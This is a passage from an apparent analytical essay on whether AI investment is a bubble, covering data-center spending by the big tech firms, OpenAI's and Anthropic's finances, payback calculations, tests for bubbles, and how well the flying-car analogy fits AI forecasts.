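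AI can speed up AI research without first being adopted by hospitals or banks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims by economists that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of additional research labor, but still considers it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later.

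The METR assessment is hard for outsiders to evaluate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also concerns the speed of invention, which Narayanan and Kapoor had distinguished from the speed of adoption. Better models will spread faster if they need less supervision and less adaptation to each workplace. If they remain unreliable outside tasks with checkable answers, doubling the pace of research will do much less for the economy. The small effects measured so far fit both possibilities, and the most useful figures for telling which is happening are the shares of hours and tasks that people hand over to AI.

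### AI and the three criteria for a general-purpose technology

AI has clearly met one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, continued improvement. The growth in time horizons is good evidence of this, even if the exact figures are uncertain. Users also pay less for a given result. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Many customers now spend more anyway, because they give AI longer and harder tasks.

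AI has not yet spread through most of the economy in the way electricity did. About a fifth of American firms used it by mid-2026, and the largest measured gains are in programming. Work that involves physical objects, or even an ordinary computer screen, has benefited much less. Zeytoon-Nejad makes a sound argument that AI has the potential to affect virtually every sector, because every sector involves analysis and decisions. AI will probably meet the criterion of widespread use, since office work exists in every industry.

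The evidence that AI leads to further invention is mixed. AI has solved open problems in mathematics and is probably speeding up its own development, much as better chips helped engineers design the next generation of chips. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its system as an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, while people still chose the priorities and judged the results. There is less evidence that the firms buying AI have produced useful inventions. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

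## Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers

AI's effect on national output may stay small for years, but the companies building data centers have to pay for them now. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans of the four largest builders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. In October, they expected their 2026 capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, to total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $250 billion in 2024.

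| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Spending in Q3 2026 | Cloud revenue in Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | $46.0 billion, up 39% |
| **Alphabet** | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | $30.7 billion, roughly doubled |
| **Microsoft** | $170 billion | About $45 billion | $33.2 billion, up 48% |
| **Meta** | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | |

Microsoft's quarterly spending is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending. Its cloud figure covers only Azure and comes from InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

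### Where the money comes from

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centers out of their other businesses. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. It fell to $62 billion in the following year, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon (2026) reported that it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over those twelve months.

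Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative for the first time in the second quarter and was −$9.1 billion in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter. Part of the shortfall may be temporary, because inventory, taxes, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

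Alphabet has also promised to spend far more. Its filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). In July, when the total was just over $800 billion, it included about $51 billion to backstop other companies' data centers (Fortune, 2026). Meta also has obligations outside its capital spending. It owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

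Profits have held up better than cash because companies record the cost of a chip gradually, as depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of its capital spending. About 65% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The quarter's equipment cost roughly $33 billion and will reduce profits by about $1.4 billion a quarter for six years. If it lasted only three years, the charge would be $2.8 billion a quarter.

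Much of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, as Wang and Chen note, and $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). Data centers supplied about 93% of the November figure. Because these sales are part of the spending on data centers, they are not independent evidence that the boom will pay off.

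### AI's share of national output

Published estimates of AI spending range from about 2% to 3.6% of US output, mostly because they count different things. US output is roughly $32 trillion a year, so the four companies' plans come to about 2.3%, but not all of that is for AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and the rest paid for things like warehouses and robots. Leaving out a similar proportion of Amazon's yearly total lowers the four companies' share to about 2%.

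Broader definitions give higher figures. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion, which includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat as purchases) and prepayments by customers. That would be 2.5% of output. The 3.6% figure comes from a chart by Parekh (2026) in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. Reaching that share would take about $1.15 trillion of spending, so the figure must include many builders besides the big four. All these shares overstate what AI adds directly to American output, because some of the data centers are abroad and many of the chips are imported.

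Comparisons with past build-outs depend just as much on definitions. Parekh's chart puts peak investment at 2.2% of output for American railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecom boom, which would make AI the largest of the three. Ahamed puts both earlier booms at nearly 5%, which would make AI the smallest. Ahamed's telecom figure counts all information technology, while Parekh's is close to Odlyzko's estimate for long-distance networks alone. AI is among the largest investment booms on record, but these figures cannot show that it is the largest.

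### OpenAI's and Anthropic's obligations

The cloud companies rent much of their new capacity to AI developers, so their plans depend on whether those developers can pay. OpenAI is the bigger worry. Its annualized revenue was stuck at about $50 billion in the autumn, and Forlini relays a report that it expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. A source told her that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last almost three years at that rate. But OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and the valuation it was asking for.

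OpenAI's commitments are much larger than its reserves. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, 3.5 times the revenue it was earning a year later. Some of its suppliers depend almost entirely on these commitments. Parekh describes one such supplier, SB Energy, a developer that has yet to complete a data center. It has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needs $174 billion of capital to deliver what it has sold.

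Anthropic is in a stronger position. It went public on November 19 in the largest initial offering on record. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By December 4 the shares were trading 45% higher, at about 32 times that revenue. If investors require a 10% return and expect Anthropic's payments to shareholders to grow by 5% a year indefinitely, the December 4 price is justified only if the company pays them about $110 billion next year. This is more than one and a half times its annualized revenue, so buyers must expect much faster growth.

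Most of Anthropic's reported net loss is an accounting charge that used no cash. Young companies often raise money by issuing securities that investors can later exchange for shares. If a company records these securities at market value, a rise in its own value increases what it owes on paper, and it has to report the increase as a loss. For example, if investors hold securities convertible into 2% of a company and its value rises from $300 billion to $800 billion, the company reports a paper loss of $10 billion. Investors record a gain when the company's value rises. Amazon reported a $9.5 billion gain on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025.

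Computing costs are a better guide to whether Anthropic's business works. In the third quarter, it had about $7 billion of revenue left after paying them. Its risk comes from longer contracts. One deal with the data-center company Nscale is worth $45 billion, more than three times the future revenue that Anthropic's own customers had guaranteed at the end of September. Anthropic can withdraw from the deal if a major project in West Virginia is late, which shifts the risk of delay to Nscale and its lenders.

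### A payback calculation

Wang and Chen give a simple condition for AI infrastructure to pay for itself:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capital spending / L + running costs + r × K

Here L is the number of years the equipment lasts, K is the money invested in it and r is the yearly return that investors require. The table applies this reasoning to $740 billion, the top of the four companies' range for 2026. It assumes a required return of 10% and yearly running costs, such as electricity and maintenance, of 5% of the original price. The return is calculated as it would be on a loan with equal yearly payments, because the amount still to be recovered shrinks over time.

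| Revenue needed each year | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| **To recover the spending** | $123 billion | $247 billion |
| **With a 10% return** | $170 billion | $298 billion |
| **With a 10% return and running costs** | $207 billion | $335 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn, and the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. That market total is nearly enough to pay for the data centers if the equipment lasts six years, but far too little if it lasts three. However, only part of what customers pay reaches the data centers' owners. If AI companies overall spent the same share of revenue on computing as Anthropic, about 59%, the owners would receive about $118 billion of the $200 billion. On these assumptions, even six years of revenue at the current level would not quite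 cover one year's spending on data centers, before counting running costs or any return on the investment.

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Buildings last much longer than chips, and if 35% of the money goes on buildings that last 20 years, the cost in the first row falls to $93 billion, or $173 billion if the chips last three years. The companies also use many of their chips themselves, to choose advertisements or answer searches, and the benefit appears as advertising revenue. Meta does not yet expect a profit from Muse, its personal AI agent, but says it can cut the cost of running it to less than a tenth within a year. Much of what the companies bought in 2026 is not yet in service, so it could not have earned anything.

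In other ways the calculation understates the revenue needed. It covers only one year's spending, but the chips bought in 2024 and 2025 are still in use and must also be paid for. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The calculation also leaves out taxes and all other companies building data centers.

In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published in the newsletter Exponential View, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers already running. To cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. Two years of that growth would multiply revenue by about 2.7. If that were only just enough, the yearly cost would be almost four times what it is now.

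The two calculations are compatible because the companies are buying capacity much faster than they are opening it. The 143% coverage also depends on how long chips last. If the whole cost were depreciation over six years, a three-year chip life would reduce the coverage to about 72%.

Growth of 64% a year would be difficult but plausible. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google together grew by about 55% in the year to the third quarter, even though they include a lot of ordinary computing, which grows more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown much faster, although its growth slowed in the autumn.

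An older estimate of the sales needed to pay for AI infrastructure now looks less alarming than it did. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that the AI infrastructure bought in 2023 and 2024 would need about $800 billion of AI sales over its lifetime. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), which reports the estimate, gives AI chips a life of three to five years. Spread over that life, the total comes to $160 billion to $267 billion of sales a year. The market has now reached that range, but only when the earliest of those chips were already three years old.

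### Circular financing and debt

In late 2025, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, by the economist Storm, made one of the fullest cases for a bubble. Storm first criticizes circular financing, which also fed the telecom boom. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which plans to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI also rents computing power from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's chips to supply it. Nvidia's competitor AMD tried to win OpenAI's business by offering it the right to buy 10% of AMD's shares for a penny each.

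Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a startup, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the startup then fails, Nvidia's shares in it are worthless, and Nvidia has lost $3 billion overall, the cost of making the chips.

These deals would be decisive if outside customers were paying little, as many customers of the companies Lucent supplied were in 2000, but Anthropic alone took in almost $17 billion in three months, mostly from usage charges. OpenAI's projected cash burn, a rough measure of how much of its spending investors are covering, is $45 billion, about 6% of what the four big builders plan to spend in 2026. The larger danger is that those builders are preparing for future sales to customers like OpenAI, which may never be able to pay.

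Storm also calls the industry's borrowing a "ticking time-bomb." Large technology companies sold $75 billion of highly rated bonds in September and October 2025 to build AI data centers, compared with an average of $32 billion a year over the previous decade. Wachter and Wachter (2026) say in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment.

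The best reply to doubts about the biggest companies is that they could stop building data centers. Amazon's operations generated $168 billion of cash in the year to September. If it had halved its capital spending, its free cash flow would have been about $63 billion instead of −$42 billion. Alphabet has raised much of its money by selling shares, including $84.8 billion worth in June. Shareholders, unlike lenders, cannot force a company into bankruptcy when it earns too little. These companies can therefore survive very bad investments, though Alphabet's commitments would make it slow to cut spending.

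The worry about debt is much more justified for smaller companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has $72 billion of liabilities. It signs leases of 15 years or more on data centers, then rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods. If prices fall before those customers renew, it will still owe the same rent.

### Short-lived chips and falling prices

Storm argues that AI chips could be obsolete within two or three years, because Nvidia releases a better generation every year. The economist David McWilliams calls them "digital lettuce." Alphabet assumes its chips have a useful life of six years. If a company assumes too long a life, it overstates its profits.

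An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to power and maintain, even if a new one is much better. Demand for computing still exceeds supply, which helps keep old chips in use. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast as the company installs new chips. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Amazon's cloud sales support his claim.

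Even so, a chip that lasts six years may earn much less in its later years. Suppose its rent falls by 30% a year. In its sixth year it would earn 17% of what it earned when new, which may still exceed its running costs, but about three quarters of its total rent would come in the first three years. A company that spread the chip's cost evenly over six years would report too much profit early on and too little later. Storm is therefore probably wrong about when most chips become useless, but right to suspect that the industry's current profits are overstated.

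Falling prices are the other half of Storm's argument. The cost of a million tokens fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, while a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens to 22,000. On those figures, an AI company's cost per query doubled. Storm also cites the writer Ed Zitron's work on OpenAI's accounts as evidence that the cost of running its models was rising faster than its revenue, and argues that cheap Chinese models would keep American companies from charging more.

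Revenue can grow even as prices fall. Customers of Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells access to AI models, used nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that the price per token fell by more than half while revenue rose. Cloud profits have not suffered so far. Amazon's cloud business kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit, up from about 35% a year earlier. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Cloud's margin widened to 36.2%. These margins will come under pressure as depreciation catches up with spending.

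Storm's prediction that customers would not pay enough for AI now looks wrong, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than eightfold between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Zitron's point about costs doesn't fit Anthropic, whose revenue comfortably exceeds its spending on computing, but it still fits OpenAI much better.

Storm also doubted that anyone could build the planned data centers in time, because power connections and skilled workers are scarce, and that now looks correct. Parekh relays reports that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked by October, and that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of planned capacity credible. Such delays make a glut like the one in fibre-optic cable less likely, but they hurt anyone who has already borrowed to buy land and chips, because interest is due even if the data center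 has no power.

In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) says he thinks most Western bubbles grow out of government policy, technology, real estate or credit, and that the AI boom combines all four. "Failure is over-specified," he writes, because trouble in any of these areas could set off a collapse. His argument is a good reason to expect surprises, especially since data centers do depend on land, loans and local politics. It is weaker as evidence of overpricing, because a sound investment can also depend on several things going right.

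### Which parts of the industry look overpriced

In May 2026 Wang and Chen examined each layer of the industry separately, because profits in one layer say little about prices in another. They do not estimate how overpriced any layer is, but they identify what could go wrong:

| Layer | What supports its value | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | High profits from scarce products | Customers order twice during a shortage, then cancel |
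| **Cloud companies** | Large existing businesses | They build to keep up with rivals and earn little on it |
| **Data centers and power** | Shortage of sites and electricity | Loans outlast the equipment they paid for |
| **Model developers** | Rapid growth in users and revenue | Competition drives prices down toward costs |
| **Applications** | Products fitted to particular jobs | Customers can switch easily |

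Events since May fit this diagnosis fairly well. The cloud companies' revenue accelerated, while the data-center developers that rely on borrowing ran into trouble. Model developers are harder to judge as a group because Anthropic's accounts were stronger than skeptics expected, but OpenAI missed its targets. Wang and Chen worried about model developers partly because private companies disclose so little, and Anthropic's public offering has removed some of that uncertainty.

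### What tests for explosive prices can show

Statistical tests offer a way to look for bubbles without estimating what an asset is worth. A speculative bubble has to keep growing, so it should leave a trace in the price. In the earlier example of a share with a fundamental value of 60 and a bubble component of 40, the bubble component grows by 10% a year. The whole price therefore rises by 4% in the first year. By the eleventh year it is rising by more than 6%, because the bubble makes up more of it. Economists call growth that speeds up in this way explosive. A common test fits the equation

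change in price = α + β × previous price + effects of recent changes + noise

If β is zero, the size of the next price change does not depend on how high the price already is. If β is clearly above zero, higher prices tend to be followed by larger increases, and the price is explosive. Newer versions, called GSADF tests, repeat this over many start and end dates, so they can detect several explosive episodes in the same data and estimate when each began.

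A positive result can come from a bubble or from a business that is growing explosively. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth, for example, rose from 48% at the end of 2025 to 144% by the second quarter of 2026. A share in the company that always sold for 20 times revenue would have tested positive over that period. Wang and Chen therefore suggest testing ratios such as price to revenue as well as prices. This helps, but a ratio can look safe when the revenue comes from a boom that will not last.

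Analysts use another method, the LPPL model, to detect accelerating growth with increasingly rapid ups and downs and to estimate when the pattern is likely to break. The results can change a great deal with the dates they choose. Wang and Chen describe how researchers could apply these methods to AI shares but do not run the tests. Even a clear positive result would only be a reason to examine revenue, costs and debt more closely.

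### Tighter lending and the share falls of autumn 2026

Lenders became much more cautious in the second half of the year. Parekh reports that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September. In mid-October CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week, and one of its bonds fell so far that its yield rose above 15%. At 15%, annual interest on $10 billion is $1.5 billion, compared with $700 million at 7%. SB Energy paused its planned share offering. Nebius, which rents out AI computing power as CoreWeave does, had raised about a fifth of the $250 billion it needed for its plans.

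Shares in the biggest companies fell next. On October 28 Alphabet reported slower growth in its search business and another quarter of negative free cash flow. Its shares then had a record fall, losing almost $500 billion in market value, according to InternetUA. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it reported results the next day. On November 5 the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about financing and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Taiwan's main index, which depends heavily on chipmakers, had its largest ever fall in points, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%.

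These falls could have happened without a bubble in AI shares, because a price also falls when fundamental value does. The share in the earlier example, with a growing dividend of 5, is worth 100 at a required return of 10% but about 88 at 10.7%. That fall of about 12% is the same size as the Nasdaq's from its October record to November 5, and it happens in the example with no change in the expected payments and no bubble beforehand.

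Several events that autumn would reasonably have lowered estimates of fundamental value. More expensive loans raise the return a data center has to earn, and new limits on construction would delay its income. Google's search revenue, which pays for much of Alphabet's construction, grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%. The analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, thought Alphabet's trouble was "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem." OpenAI's shortfall was direct evidence that AI revenue might grow more slowly than expected.

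None of this rules out a bubble either, since the same news could have convinced speculators that they could no longer resell at a higher price. To tell whether there was a bubble, one would have to know whether buyers in October expected the cash flows to justify the price or were counting on a quick resale. A few weeks of prices can settle little. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the first trades, and ten days later were 45% above it.

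## How well the flying-car comparison fits AI

Revenue and share prices show what customers and investors will pay for AI now, but not how far the technology will develop. Many writers try to predict that by comparing AI to the flying car, and they reach opposite conclusions.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

The best-known version of the flying-car comparison is "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters," a jab at Twitter's old limit on post length. The line opens the manifesto of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture-capital firm, according to Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* Thiel's partner Bruce Gibney wrote the manifesto, according to Virani (2013) in *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters*, though people usually credit Thiel. The complaint was that progress had stalled outside computing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *We wanted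 flying cars, and we got 140 characters* quotes a magazine profile in which Thiel calls the internet "a net plus, but not a big one."

Founders Fund's *What happened to the future?* lists general AI among the things that had failed to arrive, along with cheap spaceflight and faster travel, so its flying-car slogan was not an argument against AI. It calls AI research "relatively poorly funded" and predicts that powerful AI would be among the most lucrative advances in history. In February 2026, the firm helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic at a $380 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). Anthropic was worth about four times as much at its offer price in November, so Thiel's firm has a large financial interest in AI's success.

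The anthropologist David Graeber (2012), in *Of flying cars and the declining rate of profit*, made a similar complaint from the political left. He argued that industrialists had moved factories to countries with cheap labor instead of paying for robots, and that research money had shifted from rockets and robots toward information and medical technology. He also complained that there were no robots to walk the dog or take clothes to the laundromat, and no computers "we can have an interesting conversation with." Ten years later, people could have such conversations with ChatGPT.

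*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) replies that digital technologies also change physical industries, such as logistics and drug discovery. AI may well do the same, but its measured effect on national output is still too small to prove Thiel wrong.

Skeptics use the comparison to predict that AI will disappoint. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow (2024), in *You were promised a jetpack by liars*, called AI and self-driving cars "the new jetpacks." In the 1960s Wendell Moore of Bell Aircraft kept telling reporters that everyone would have a jetpack within a year or two. Almost all the famous demonstrations used the same machine and the same pilot, and the machine could fly for at most 21 seconds, or about a third of a mile at 60 miles per hour. Doctorow is right that a demonstration can hide a machine's limits. But a bigger fuel tank would only have made the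 jetpack heavier and more dangerous, whereas Waymo's cars kept improving and were already carrying paying passengers when he wrote.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized a forecast of very rapid AI progress by recalling a 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. He also seriously doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. METR found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's progress by October 2026, which suggests that the forecast was not far off on this point. Some of these critics sell books or newsletters, but they have much less money at stake than AI's investors.

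In *Flying Car Syndrome*, James Altucher, who publishes investment newsletters, dismisses people who write off a technology as hype because it does not produce science-fiction results almost overnight. He ends by calling AI a "massive investment opportunity." The title is an odd choice, because people who doubted flying cars were right. Altucher also expected AI to transform industries such as agriculture and logistics before popular consumer products appeared. So far, consumers have adopted AI much faster than it has changed most industries.

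### Whether flying cars ever made economic sense

Some people on internet forums about AI risk also cite flying cars to argue against short AI timelines. Many futurists after the Second World War expected flying cars to become common without noticing how impractical they were. AI forecasters may now be making mistakes that are just as hard for them to see, so anyone who is 95% sure that AI will kill everybody within five years is probably overconfident.

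The other side answers that flying cars never made economic sense, while AI does. A flight costs more than most commuters' time is worth. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Econlib, adds that flying cars could not give people the freedom they want in cities and that nobody uses them in less crowded places either.

A rough calculation supports this answer. Suppose a commuter values an hour at $50 and would save an hour a day by flying, 230 days a year. The time saved is worth $11,500 a year. Terrafugia's Transition would have cost at least $350,000, and at 10% a year, tying up that money costs $35,000 annually before fuel, insurance or a hangar. The purchase would make sense only if the commuter's time were worth more than $150 an hour. A $20-a-month chatbot subscription pays for itself if it saves the same person 24 minutes a month.

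It is less clear whether AI is profitable for the companies that supply it. One participant estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, returned more than 100% a year on a training cost of $60 million. That estimate leaves out the cost of research and failed experiments, and OpenAI is still losing money. Profitability also doesn't fully answer the objection, because a profitable product can still fall far short of what people predict for it. The same participant agreed that near-certain extinction within five years was unlikely.

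### Flying cars, self-driving cars and AI feature by feature

| | Flying cars | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Are partial versions useful?** | Hardly | Yes, as driver assistance or taxis in mapped cities | Yes, as chatbots and coding assistants |
| **Are there paying customers?** | A handful | Yes, for hundreds of thousands of rides a week | Yes, worth about $130 billion a year to two companies |
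| **How fast does the cost fall?** | It rose | Unclear, since Waymo does not publish its costs | At least 9-fold a year for a fixed test score, by a 2025 estimate |
| **What does one failure cost?** | Often lives | Sometimes lives | Usually some time, but sometimes far more |
| **Does it need approval before sale?** | Yes | Yes, in California and many other places | Not for general chatbots in the US, but for many medical uses |
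| **Must new infrastructure come first?** | Landing sites and traffic control | Maps and depots, but not roads | Data centers and power, though users already have phones |

The first difference matters most. A car that almost flies is no better than an ordinary car, so Moulton Taylor had to finish a working flying car before he could sell any. AI companies could sell chatbots that made frequent mistakes and use the sales to raise money for better models. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes AI as getting "a bit more useful every month." Self-driving cars fall in between, because driver assistance sold well but did not replace the driver.

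Flying cars also became more expensive, while AI became cheaper. Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile cost $3,000 in 1937, or roughly $70,000 in today's money. The Transition would have cost at least five times as much, even after engineers had worked on flying cars for another 80 years.

The need for infrastructure is a weaker test, because many successful technologies have needed it too. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, point out that cars, railroads, electricity and computers all needed large investments before they became dominant. Infrastructure can still financially ruin the people who pay for it.

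The table's single column for AI hides large differences between its uses. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026) argues that AI powers many tools, each at a different stage. He helps companies adopt AI, so he has an interest in defending it, but the point is sound. The table mostly describes chatbots and coding assistants. A household robot or an AI doctor working alone would get very different entries.

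### Where the comparison still holds

Few homes have a robot that does the laundry, even though Graeber's other wish, a computer that can hold a conversation, has come true. One reason is that a physical mistake can cost much more than a bad answer. Suppose a robot saves $5 of work per load of laundry but injures someone once in 100,000 loads. If an injury costs $1 million, injuries add $10 to the cost of each load. Even if the robot were free, it would have to injure someone less than once in 200,000 loads to be worth using.

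The maker would also have to prove that the robot was this safe. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 loads without an injury. A hundred robots each doing 20 loads a day could finish in ten months, which is much easier than the comparable test of fatal crashes for self-driving cars. However, a major software update might require another test. Household robots share the flying car's safety problem, but theirs looks more manageable.

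Unsupervised medical care is harder, because a wrong decision can kill and regulators often have to approve the product first. AI that only advises a doctor is useful but still takes the doctor's time. In *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, Sun-ha Hong (2026) recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that machines would completely outperform radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

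Better AI may not speed up physical work much. George Hotz (geohot, 2026), an engineer whose company sells driver-assistance devices, notes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* that a chip takes three months to make and cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, however clever the designer is. If a device needs ten rounds of prototypes at four months each, development takes more than three years. An excellent AI designer might need only five rounds, which would halve the time, but each round would still take about four months.

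The best remaining version of the comparison is about the gap between today's AI products and much larger promises. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), David Karpf, a professor with a book to promote, calls the promised AI future "vaporware," a product announced but never delivered, though he accepts that the word doesn't fit today's AI. He describes the success of coding tools as "interesting, but bounded." On this view, even a billion users show only that people want the current product.

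The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares current AI methods to airplanes. Airplanes improved enormously during the twentieth century, but none could have reached the Moon, because that took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks thinks human-level intelligence is similarly beyond the reach of current AI methods. The analogy explains how this could be true but is not evidence for it. AI's mathematical results of November 2026 show that its abilities extend well beyond routine coding, but progress could still be much slower in work that requires judgment.

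Brooks made a more testable argument from self-driving cars. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, a leader of the self-driving industry, had estimated that self-driving cars would take 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that human-level AI could not be close. Waymo's cars were driving themselves in mapped cities much sooner than that, and AI solved famous mathematical problems before anyone could buy a car that drives itself everywhere. An AI that cannot drive still lacks an ordinary human ability, but its driving is a poor guide to how soon it will master other tasks.

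Steady progress in the past does not guarantee that AI will do the larger things people have promised, either. Graeber notes that the fastest speed at which anyone had traveled rose from about 100 miles per hour in 1900 to about 25,000 in 1969. The record doubled roughly every nine years, and at that rate it would have reached about 780,000 miles per hour by 2012, but it had not changed since 1969. Going 31 times as fast as the 1969 record would have taken almost 1,000 times as much energy, and nobody had a good enough reason to pay for it. Growth in AI's time horizons could also stop if the next improvement costs more than customers or investors will pay.

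### Remembered failures and forgotten successes

Flying cars come to mind easily because they failed. In 1926, the year Henry Ford introduced the Flivver, the inventor Nikola Tesla predicted in Collier's magazine that people would carry telephones in their vest pockets. Few people now cite this as a futuristic promise, because pocket telephones are ordinary. Graeber himself points out that readers of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells around 1900 imagined flying machines, submarines, radio and television, and mostly got them.

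Speech recognition would once have been a good flying-car example. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Roberto Pieraccini, who worked in the field, admits that he and his colleagues said for decades that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. Bill Gates's predicted dates for mainstream speech recognition ranged from 2002 to 2015. The technology eventually met their expectations, though by a completely different method, so it is no longer a warning about hype.

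People can overestimate how often forecasts fail if they remember failures more readily than successes. For example, if 70 out of 100 forecasts failed, and people remembered half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they would remember 35 failures and 3 successes. They would conclude that 92% of forecasts fail, when the true figure is 70%.

The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) deliberately excludes forecasts that came true on time and classifies each entry as either falsified or still open. It lists Simon and Newell's chess prediction as falsified, although the entry notes that the prediction came true later. The archive is useful for checking what people promised, but it cannot show how often AI forecasts fail.

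Enthusiasts have the opposite bias. The Founders Fund manifesto cites the heads of major computer companies who doubted that individuals would ever want a computer, but it leaves out the skeptics who were right. Skeptics' mistakes are easy to forget too. In 2024 Widder and Hicks described the AI bubble as already deflating, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue is now more than 40 times its revenue for that whole year. To measure how often either side is right, researchers would have to collect forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes and then count them all.

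## What base rates say about booms and about imminent transformative AI

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. People discussing AI often conflate three base rates: how often hyped technologies reach wide use, how often investment booms end in a bust, and how often anything transforms the whole economy. Each rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that someone chose as comparable.

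### How often hyped technologies reach wide use

The technology advisory firm Gartner has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. It is a curve on which a new technology rises to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly into ordinary use. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve where it believes they stand. Enthusiasts often cite the curve to argue that disappointment is a stage on the way to success.

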